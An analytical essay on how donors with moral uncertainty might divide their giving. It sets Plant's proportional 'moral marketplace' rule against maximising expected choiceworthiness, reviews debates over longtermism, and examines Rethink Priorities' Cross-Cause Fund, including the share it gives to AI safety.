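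Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism will be too timid. At some point, someone following such a theory must refuse a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a larger prize, however much larger it is.

Plant's answer to the defenders of MEC is that moral and factual uncertainty may call for different treatment. He compares two choices:

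| Case | Safe option | Alternative | Expected value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Save one life for certain | A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives | 1,000 lives |
| Life or Soul | Save one life for certain | A certain conversion, worth a billion lives if the religion is true, which has a one-in-a-million chance | 1,000 lives |

MEC treats the two cases alike. Plant thinks that taking the gamble in Lives is not a mistake, but choosing the conversion in Life or Soul is. A donor who wins the gamble in Lives certainly gets something valuable, whereas a donor who chooses the conversion in Life or Soul is sure to get it, but it is almost certainly worthless.

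Many people will share this intuition, but the example is a poor test of it because whether conversion saves anyone from hell is mainly a question of fact. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use heaven as an example of uncertainty about facts. An ordinary utilitarian would agree that rescuing someone from eternal torment is enormously valuable if hell exists. The utilitarian representative might therefore spend its whole share on conversions, in which case bargaining would not protect the donor. A better test would be a donor who knows exactly what her money will do for a forest, and has one-in-a-million credence that preserving it matters as much as saving a billion people. Plant's verdict is still plausible there, though the case is less like the choices donors actually face.

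The same difficulty arises in an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But about 10 billion billion of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering. Whether insects are sentient is a question of fact. If she has 70% credence in a moral theory on which all suffering counts equally, its representative controls 70% of her resources and may spend that entire share on insects.

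Plant's objection is therefore narrower than the word "fanaticism" suggests. His proposal limits the influence of moral theories that someone thinks are probably false, but not the gambles a representative can take with its own share. The representative of the total view, for example, may spend everything it has on a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, if the future at stake is large enough.

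### Paying to find out which theory is true

If someone is unsure which moral theory is right, it is often worth studying the question before acting. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how to calculate what this study is worth in money under MEC. They imagine a foundation with $10 million. For every $100, it can either provide a year of healthy human life or get 3,800 hens out of cages for a year. Its leader is 99% sure that the improvement in the hens' lives has no value, and has 1% credence that the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On her current credences, she should fund the human charity. But if the improvement does have that value, her money would do 38 times as much good on the hen campaign, so she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of the budget to find out whether it does.

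Plant worried that bargaining can't explain why such research is worthwhile. In Wise Philanthropist, someone has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours poverty relief, and expects to have 50% in each after more study. The AI safety representative would gain money from the study and the poverty representative would lose money, so they would disagree about whether to do it. (Plant's post reverses these roles by mistake.) Lloyd pointed out that anyone who expects the evidence to move her to 50% should already be at 50%, but he agreed that the worry doesn't depend on this detail.

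He replaced the example with an oracle that, for a fee, reveals which of two equally credible theories is true. Each representative is supposed to be certain of its own theory, so each expects the oracle to confirm that theory. If each instead thought it had an even chance of losing everything, neither might want to pay. In Lloyd's worked example, both score their usual compromise at 900, and each expects to score 1,000 minus the fee if they consult the oracle. Both will therefore pay any fee below 100, the same limit as under MEC.

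Plant replied that the other representatives are just as certain and won't change their minds, and suggested adding some undecided ones. Lloyd answered that the representatives don't need to be persuaded, because the oracle changes the person's credences, and those determine how much each representative owns.

Lloyd's reply works when credences are equal, but it gives a much lower price in the foundation's case. The representative of the human-only theory already controls 99% of the budget and is certain that the oracle would give it the remaining 1%, so it will agree to a fee of at most $100,000. The hen representative would pay more, but $100,000 is all it has. It can't offer promises about what it would do if it won, because the other representative is certain that it won't. The marketplace therefore supports spending at most $100,000 on an answer that is worth $2.7 million under MEC.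 This bears out the commenter's suspicion that bargaining would sometimes undervalue moral information, and the problem is worst when an unlikely theory would make a great difference if it were true.

### Deals made on old evidence

In 2014, the writer Wei Dai posed a puzzle for any approach in which moral theories can trade. Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, both think the universe is equally likely to support an almost unimaginable amount of computation, and so of future life, or only a much smaller amount. They make a bet. If the universe supports the smaller amount, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it supports the larger amount, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because extra money would be so much more valuable to him in the larger universe.

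Dai then imagined Tom and Eve as parts of one person. Physicists' best current guess is that the universe is the smaller kind, so the total utilitarian part would have lost the bet and given up its influence. Someone with substantial credence in total utilitarianism would have to behave as if she had almost none, because of a deal she never made. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai later accepted that a total utilitarian might reject this argument for various reasons.

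Lloyd called the worry "entirely well-taken", and it is one reason why his theory has the person follow the deal that the representatives would have made if they had always had the person's present evidence. In one of his examples, two representatives make a deal when there is a 20% chance that 100 more units of money will arrive. Under that deal, about 75 of those units would go to the first representative's preferred use. If they had known that the money was coming, they would have settled on about 55. Lloyd says that once the money arrives, the person should give about 55 units to that use. In Dai's puzzle, the total utilitarian part would therefore keep its share, since nobody would have made that bet knowing how large the universe was.

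This gives a sensible answer for a donor today, but it removes much of the reason to bet or insure against uncertain facts. Tom and Eve both thought their bet made them better off. If every such deal is recalculated once the facts are known, the losing side never has to honour it, so the representatives can't make deals that both sides expect to gain from. Dai had noticed that without these trades, a person may choose an option that all her moral theories rank below another available one.

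## How much should go to existential risk and AI safety

Plant ended his 2022 sketch with the rule that a donor should give longtermist causes a share of her resources equal to her credence in the moral views on which longtermism is true. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, or on stronger versions the top one. The same rule applies to any other cause, whose share should match her credence in the moral views that make it the priority.

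Suppose a donor with £10,000 has 30% credence in the total view, 35% in a person-affecting view that counts farm animals and 35% in one that counts only humans. If the first view favours existential risk, the second factory farming and the third poverty, she gives these causes £3,000, £3,500 and £3,500 respectively. Under MEC, the whole £10,000 would go to one cause, probably existential risk.

The rule holds only if the theories' priorities are unrelated, so that their representatives have nothing to trade. Plant thinks the main causes in effective altruism meet this condition, since reducing factory farming hardly affects the risk from AI, and vice versa. When the representatives can trade, the shares may be quite different. In Two Binary Choices, Jenny has only 50% credence in total utilitarianism but gives all of her $1 million to reducing extinction risk.

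Plant objects only to the conclusion that everyone should give nearly everything to longtermist causes, almost regardless of what they believe. He accepts that someone who is nearly certain of longtermism may do so. Someone who finds longtermism implausible should still give these causes something, which he says longtermists may consider "a victory of sorts". If every donor in the world had 5% credence in longtermism and followed the rule, longtermist causes would get 5% of all charitable giving, which is probably far more than they get now.

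A person's resources also include her working time, which is harder to divide. In a case Plant calls Road Ahead, a student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises poverty. She must choose between a career in AI safety research and one in international development, and she can donate to either cause. She would probably achieve little in either field if she split her career, so Plant suggests she might specialise in one and donate considerably more to the other. If her career and her donations are worth the same, she could work in development and give 80% of her donations to AI safety, which would get 40% of her total resources.

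### Why Plant doubts longtermism

The rule gives no figure until a donor settles her credences. Plant is sceptical of longtermism and explains why in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), a review of MacAskill's book-length case for longtermism, written for the general public.

MacAskill's case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant replies that these don't show that the future is a priority, because the same could be said of philosophers, and it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. He says MacAskill would need to compare longtermism with rivals such as global poverty, but doesn't. Jack Malde, a longtermist who blogs about economics and ethics, concedes that MacAskill's book may be too vague about how much should go to longtermist causes. Malde himself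 thinks society should ideally reorganise itself around improving the far future.

Plant's second objection is to the premise that future people count. MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space, but people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do. Almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on our choices. It is much less clear that we can benefit or harm hypothetical people.

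Our choices also affect who is born. If a policy causes Bob to be born instead of Angela, it doesn't make Angela's life better, and Plant doubts that existing is better for Bob than never existing. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Plant concludes that we can't make the far future better for anyone in particular, which seems to make MacAskill's third premise false as well.

Malde thinks this proves too much. Suppose someone buries millions of landmines that will explode in 200 years, and this changes who is born. If the victims' lives are still worth living overall, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet burying the landmines is obviously wrong. Plant accepts that philosophers tend to reject person-affecting views because of implications like this, but suspects they have done so too quickly. The two also disagree about how popular these views are, and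 neither has a survey of philosophers to settle it. Malde considers them fringe, whereas Plant says that a large minority of the people he meets in philosophy seminars hold them, far more than hold the total view.

Malde also points out that longtermism doesn't depend entirely on the value of creating people. MacAskill says in the book that someone who sees no loss in the absence of future generations could still care about how good life is while civilisation lasts. She might work on climate change, better institutions or making sure AI has good goals. Plant replied that the leading longtermist cause is preventing existential risk so that many happy generations can exist, and that this has much less value on a person-affecting view.

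Plant's third objection is that there is no convincing historical example of anyone deliberately changing the very long run. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant notes that in other movements, such as those for women's rights and animal rights, many people had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he thinks, their achievement would be magnificent but its effect would be brief on the million-year timescale of MacAskill's book. Plant also doubts that we live at an unusually pivotal time, and notes that MacAskill has argued against that idea elsewhere.

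Malde answers that some things are new. People can now destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons and may soon be able to do so with engineered pandemics or AI, and for the first time a community is trying to influence the far future. He adds that if the pivotal time is still to come, longtermists can save money and build their movement until it arrives.

Malde is right that someone who prevents extinction doesn't need to show that reforms can last for a million years, because extinction would be permanent, although the benefit will last only if later generations survive too. But most of what extinction would destroy is the lives of hypothetical people, so person-affecting views make the most difference here. Malde's alternatives to preventing extinction, such as better institutions, are less exposed to that objection of Plant's, but they need the kind of lasting influence that Plant can't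 find in history.

### Which doubts reduce the share

Moral doubts about whether hypothetical people matter reduce the total view's share of the money, while factual doubts about whether anyone can influence the future affect only how that view's representative spends its share.

Suppose a donor has 30% credence in the total view and thinks there is only a 10% chance that her money can affect existential risk at all. Suppose also that, if it can, a pound spent on existential risk does 300 times as much good on the total view as a pound spent on poverty. With a 10% chance of having any effect, it still does 30 times as much good in expectation, so the total view's representative spends its whole 30% on existential risk, rather than 3% (30% times 10%). If the chance were below 1 in 300, the representative would switch to poverty and existential risk would get nothing.

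This may explain an apparent inconsistency in Plant's own position. He ends his review by comparing longtermism to an expedition to find El Dorado and saying he will "sit this one out". But in a comment on a quiz about population ethics, he said he was sympathetic to a person-affecting view but gave some weight to possible lives. By his own rule, he should give something to longtermist causes, unless he thinks the chance of influencing the far future is so small that even a believer in the total view should spend her money elsewhere.

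The quiz also shows how a view can decide a choice even when someone has little credence in it. One question compared two populations that were identical except that the second contained an extra person with a miserable life. The two are equally good on the person-affecting view that Plant favours, but he judged the second worse because he also gives some weight to possible lives. The same reasoning applies to existential risk. If two policies are equally good for everyone alive today and one makes extinction less likely, the person-affecting representative has no reason to object to the safer policy, so even a small credence in the total view is enough to favour it.

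### AI risk without longtermism

Plant's last objection to MacAskill is that longtermism may not change our priorities very much. MacAskill wants more work on AI, pandemics and war, but people already have reasons to care about these. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the publication of MacAskill's book and Plant's review. Plant wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) now seemed "a very present concern".

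This matters for his rule, because the share for AI safety then need not equal anyone's credence in longtermism. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people who are alive now, and that is terrible on a person-affecting view too. Suppose, for illustration, that a malaria charity saves a life for £4,000. Then £1 billion saves 250,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, £1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 32,000. (This ignores the fact that children saved from malaria have more years ahead of them than the average person.)

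If AI safety work can do better than that, the person-affecting representative should fund it too. Both representatives might then choose AI safety, and a donor with only 1% credence in the total view would give it everything, at least until its best projects had enough money. The 60/40 split in Poverty or Robots therefore depends on the factual assumption that poverty relief is the best way to help people who are already alive.

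The share for AI safety could also be smaller than one's credence in longtermism. The total view's representative might decide that preventing engineered pandemics is a better use of its money, or that AI safety has no good projects left to fund.

Malde adds that AI could do lasting harm without causing extinction, for example by keeping humanity in a miserable state it can't escape. He thinks this would be very bad on almost any plausible person-affecting view, because the non-identity problem has less force when the future people would have lives worse than not existing.

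Plant says little in his more recent interviews about how much to spend on AI safety. AI doesn't come up in *Beyond saving lives* (Greenberg, 2025), a podcast interview about measuring happiness. He does say there that people who care about the far future or about animals seldom discuss in detail how to trade these off against other causes, and mostly choose one or the other by intuition. *How to Do the Most Good* (Harris, 2025), another podcast interview, covers the effects AI might have on human flourishing and whether people will find meaning in a future without work. These questions concern people who survive the arrival of advanced AI, and they fit his research on wellbeing better than extinction does.

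### The Cross-Cause Fund

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has made the most developed attempt to turn ideas like Plant's into a budget. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to other funds. At launch there were eight: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

The calculation starts from estimates of how much good each fund does with extra money. Researchers then score the funds under 14 worldviews, each with its own credence. The worldviews differ over how much animals matter, how much weight to give the far future and how strongly to avoid risk. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that just received money, to reflect diminishing returns.

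Researchers disagree about how to combine the worldviews, so the model combines them in several ways and averages the results, weighted by the researchers' credence in each method. It used nine methods at launch and six by November 2026. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists MEC and Nash bargaining among the six.

At launch, 46% of the money was to go to animal welfare, a figure that one commenter questioned because of the pace of AI progress. The other 54% was to be split among global health, AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* homepage that it is less confident about how to divide the money among the three catastrophic risks than about the rest of the allocation.

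Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, told the commenter that the model already cut the estimated effectiveness of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, in case AI caused a catastrophe or made their work pointless. He had settled on 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI labs. Raising the cut to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety, because some worldviews avoid long shots even when the other funds look worse. The three catastrophic risks together got less money, probably because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The current version adjusts each fund separately for AI, up or down.

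Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed just over $700,000, less than one of the model's $2 million steps. At that scale, diminishing returns are a weak reason to split the money, so the case for splitting it depends more on uncertainty about which worldview is right.

### Plant's comments on the fund

Plant admires the project and says one of its methods, which Rethink Priorities calls "proportional allocation", is the moral marketplace theory he helped develop. He and his co-authors had offered only a toy model, and Rethink Priorities has put it into practice.

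The fund departs from that theory in one important way, because its worldviews combine moral commitments with beliefs about facts. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away, on the grounds that we are clueless about such distant effects. If money follows credence, 30% of the budget is allocated without regard to the far future because of this doubt about facts. In the moral marketplace, the total view's representative would instead account for the doubt when spending its own share. It might discount far-future benefits by 30%, but if it had originally preferred existential risk to poverty by 300 to 1, it would still prefer it by 210 to 1. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, acknowledges that it doesn't separate cluelessness from person-affecting views very well.

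Plant's main theoretical criticism is that the results may depend on how the model divides up morality. He sees a moral theory as a combination of positions in many separate debates, and estimates that there are about 6,000 possible theories. Just 13 yes-or-no debates would allow 8,192 combinations. Ideally each theory would have its own worldview, but that is impractical, so he suggests considering only the debates that affect the decision, though he says he hasn't fully worked this out.

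If the theories have nothing to trade, splitting one into several versions that all favour the same cause doesn't change how much each cause gets, because the versions' shares add up to the original share. The danger is that a list of 14 leaves out theories with different priorities.

Splitting a theory into versions matters more when the theories can trade. In the procreation case, a donor with 80% credence in total utilitarianism puts about 56% of her money into fertility. If she divides total utilitarianism into two identical versions with 40% credence each, the same formula, extended to three bargainers, counts the total utilitarian gain twice, and fertility's share rises to about 60%. My Favourite Theory has a similar problem with Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism, but the effect here is much milder.

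Plant also complains, "semi-self-interestedly", that the fund leaves out the Happier Lives Institute's own fund. Under his theory, any project that might be the best would get funding, so he asks whether Rethink Priorities has 0% credence that wellbeing consists in happiness, or that improving human happiness could be the best thing to do.

That doesn't follow, because Rethink Priorities says it left out many strong funds for lack of capacity and that their absence doesn't reflect a judgement about their cost-effectiveness. But the omission could still distort the result, because a representative who cares only about happiness must choose from the funds on the list, even if the best one for increasing happiness isn't there.

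### How much depends on the method

*We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) had already shown how much the choice of method can matter. Davis used an online tool that allocates a budget based on credences in several moral theories. He gave it nine invented projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and tried several sets of credences, including equal credence in every theory.

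He found that the method alone could determine which cause got most of the money. With the same moral and factual inputs, some methods gave at least 75% to global health, others to animals, and others to catastrophic risks. In some cases, one cause got nearly everything.

Adding a tenth project, to reduce the worst methods of pest control, also changed the results. The effect was largest under the Borda count, in which each theory ranks the projects and a project earns points for every project ranked below it. A new project can therefore change the difference in points between two existing projects, even if every theory still ranks those two in the same order.

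A donor can't use these figures to decide how much to give to AI safety, because the projects were invented and few people have equal credence in every moral theory. But the figures do show that she can't work out the amount from her moral views and the facts alone. Davis thinks the evidence for any particular method is weak because it consists largely of intuitions about cases, and he takes this as a reason to diversify. His criticism also applies to Plant's method, which relies on intuitions about Torn Up.

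Plant recognised in 2022 that people will be unsure whether to accept bargaining, MEC or My Favourite Theory, and he wasn't sure that bargaining could help with this further uncertainty. The Cross-Cause Fund handles it by averaging the methods' allocations, which amounts to proportional division among methods instead of moral theories. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any single method more than 50% credence.

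This averaging can greatly increase the share for existential risk. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in the total view, on which existential risk is again 300 times as cost-effective as poverty. Plant's rule gives existential risk 10% of her money, and MEC gives it 100%. If she has 80% credence in Plant's approach and 20% in MEC, the average is 28%, and 20 of those 28 percentage points come from MEC, which she thinks is probably wrong. With 50% credence in each, existential risk would get 55%.
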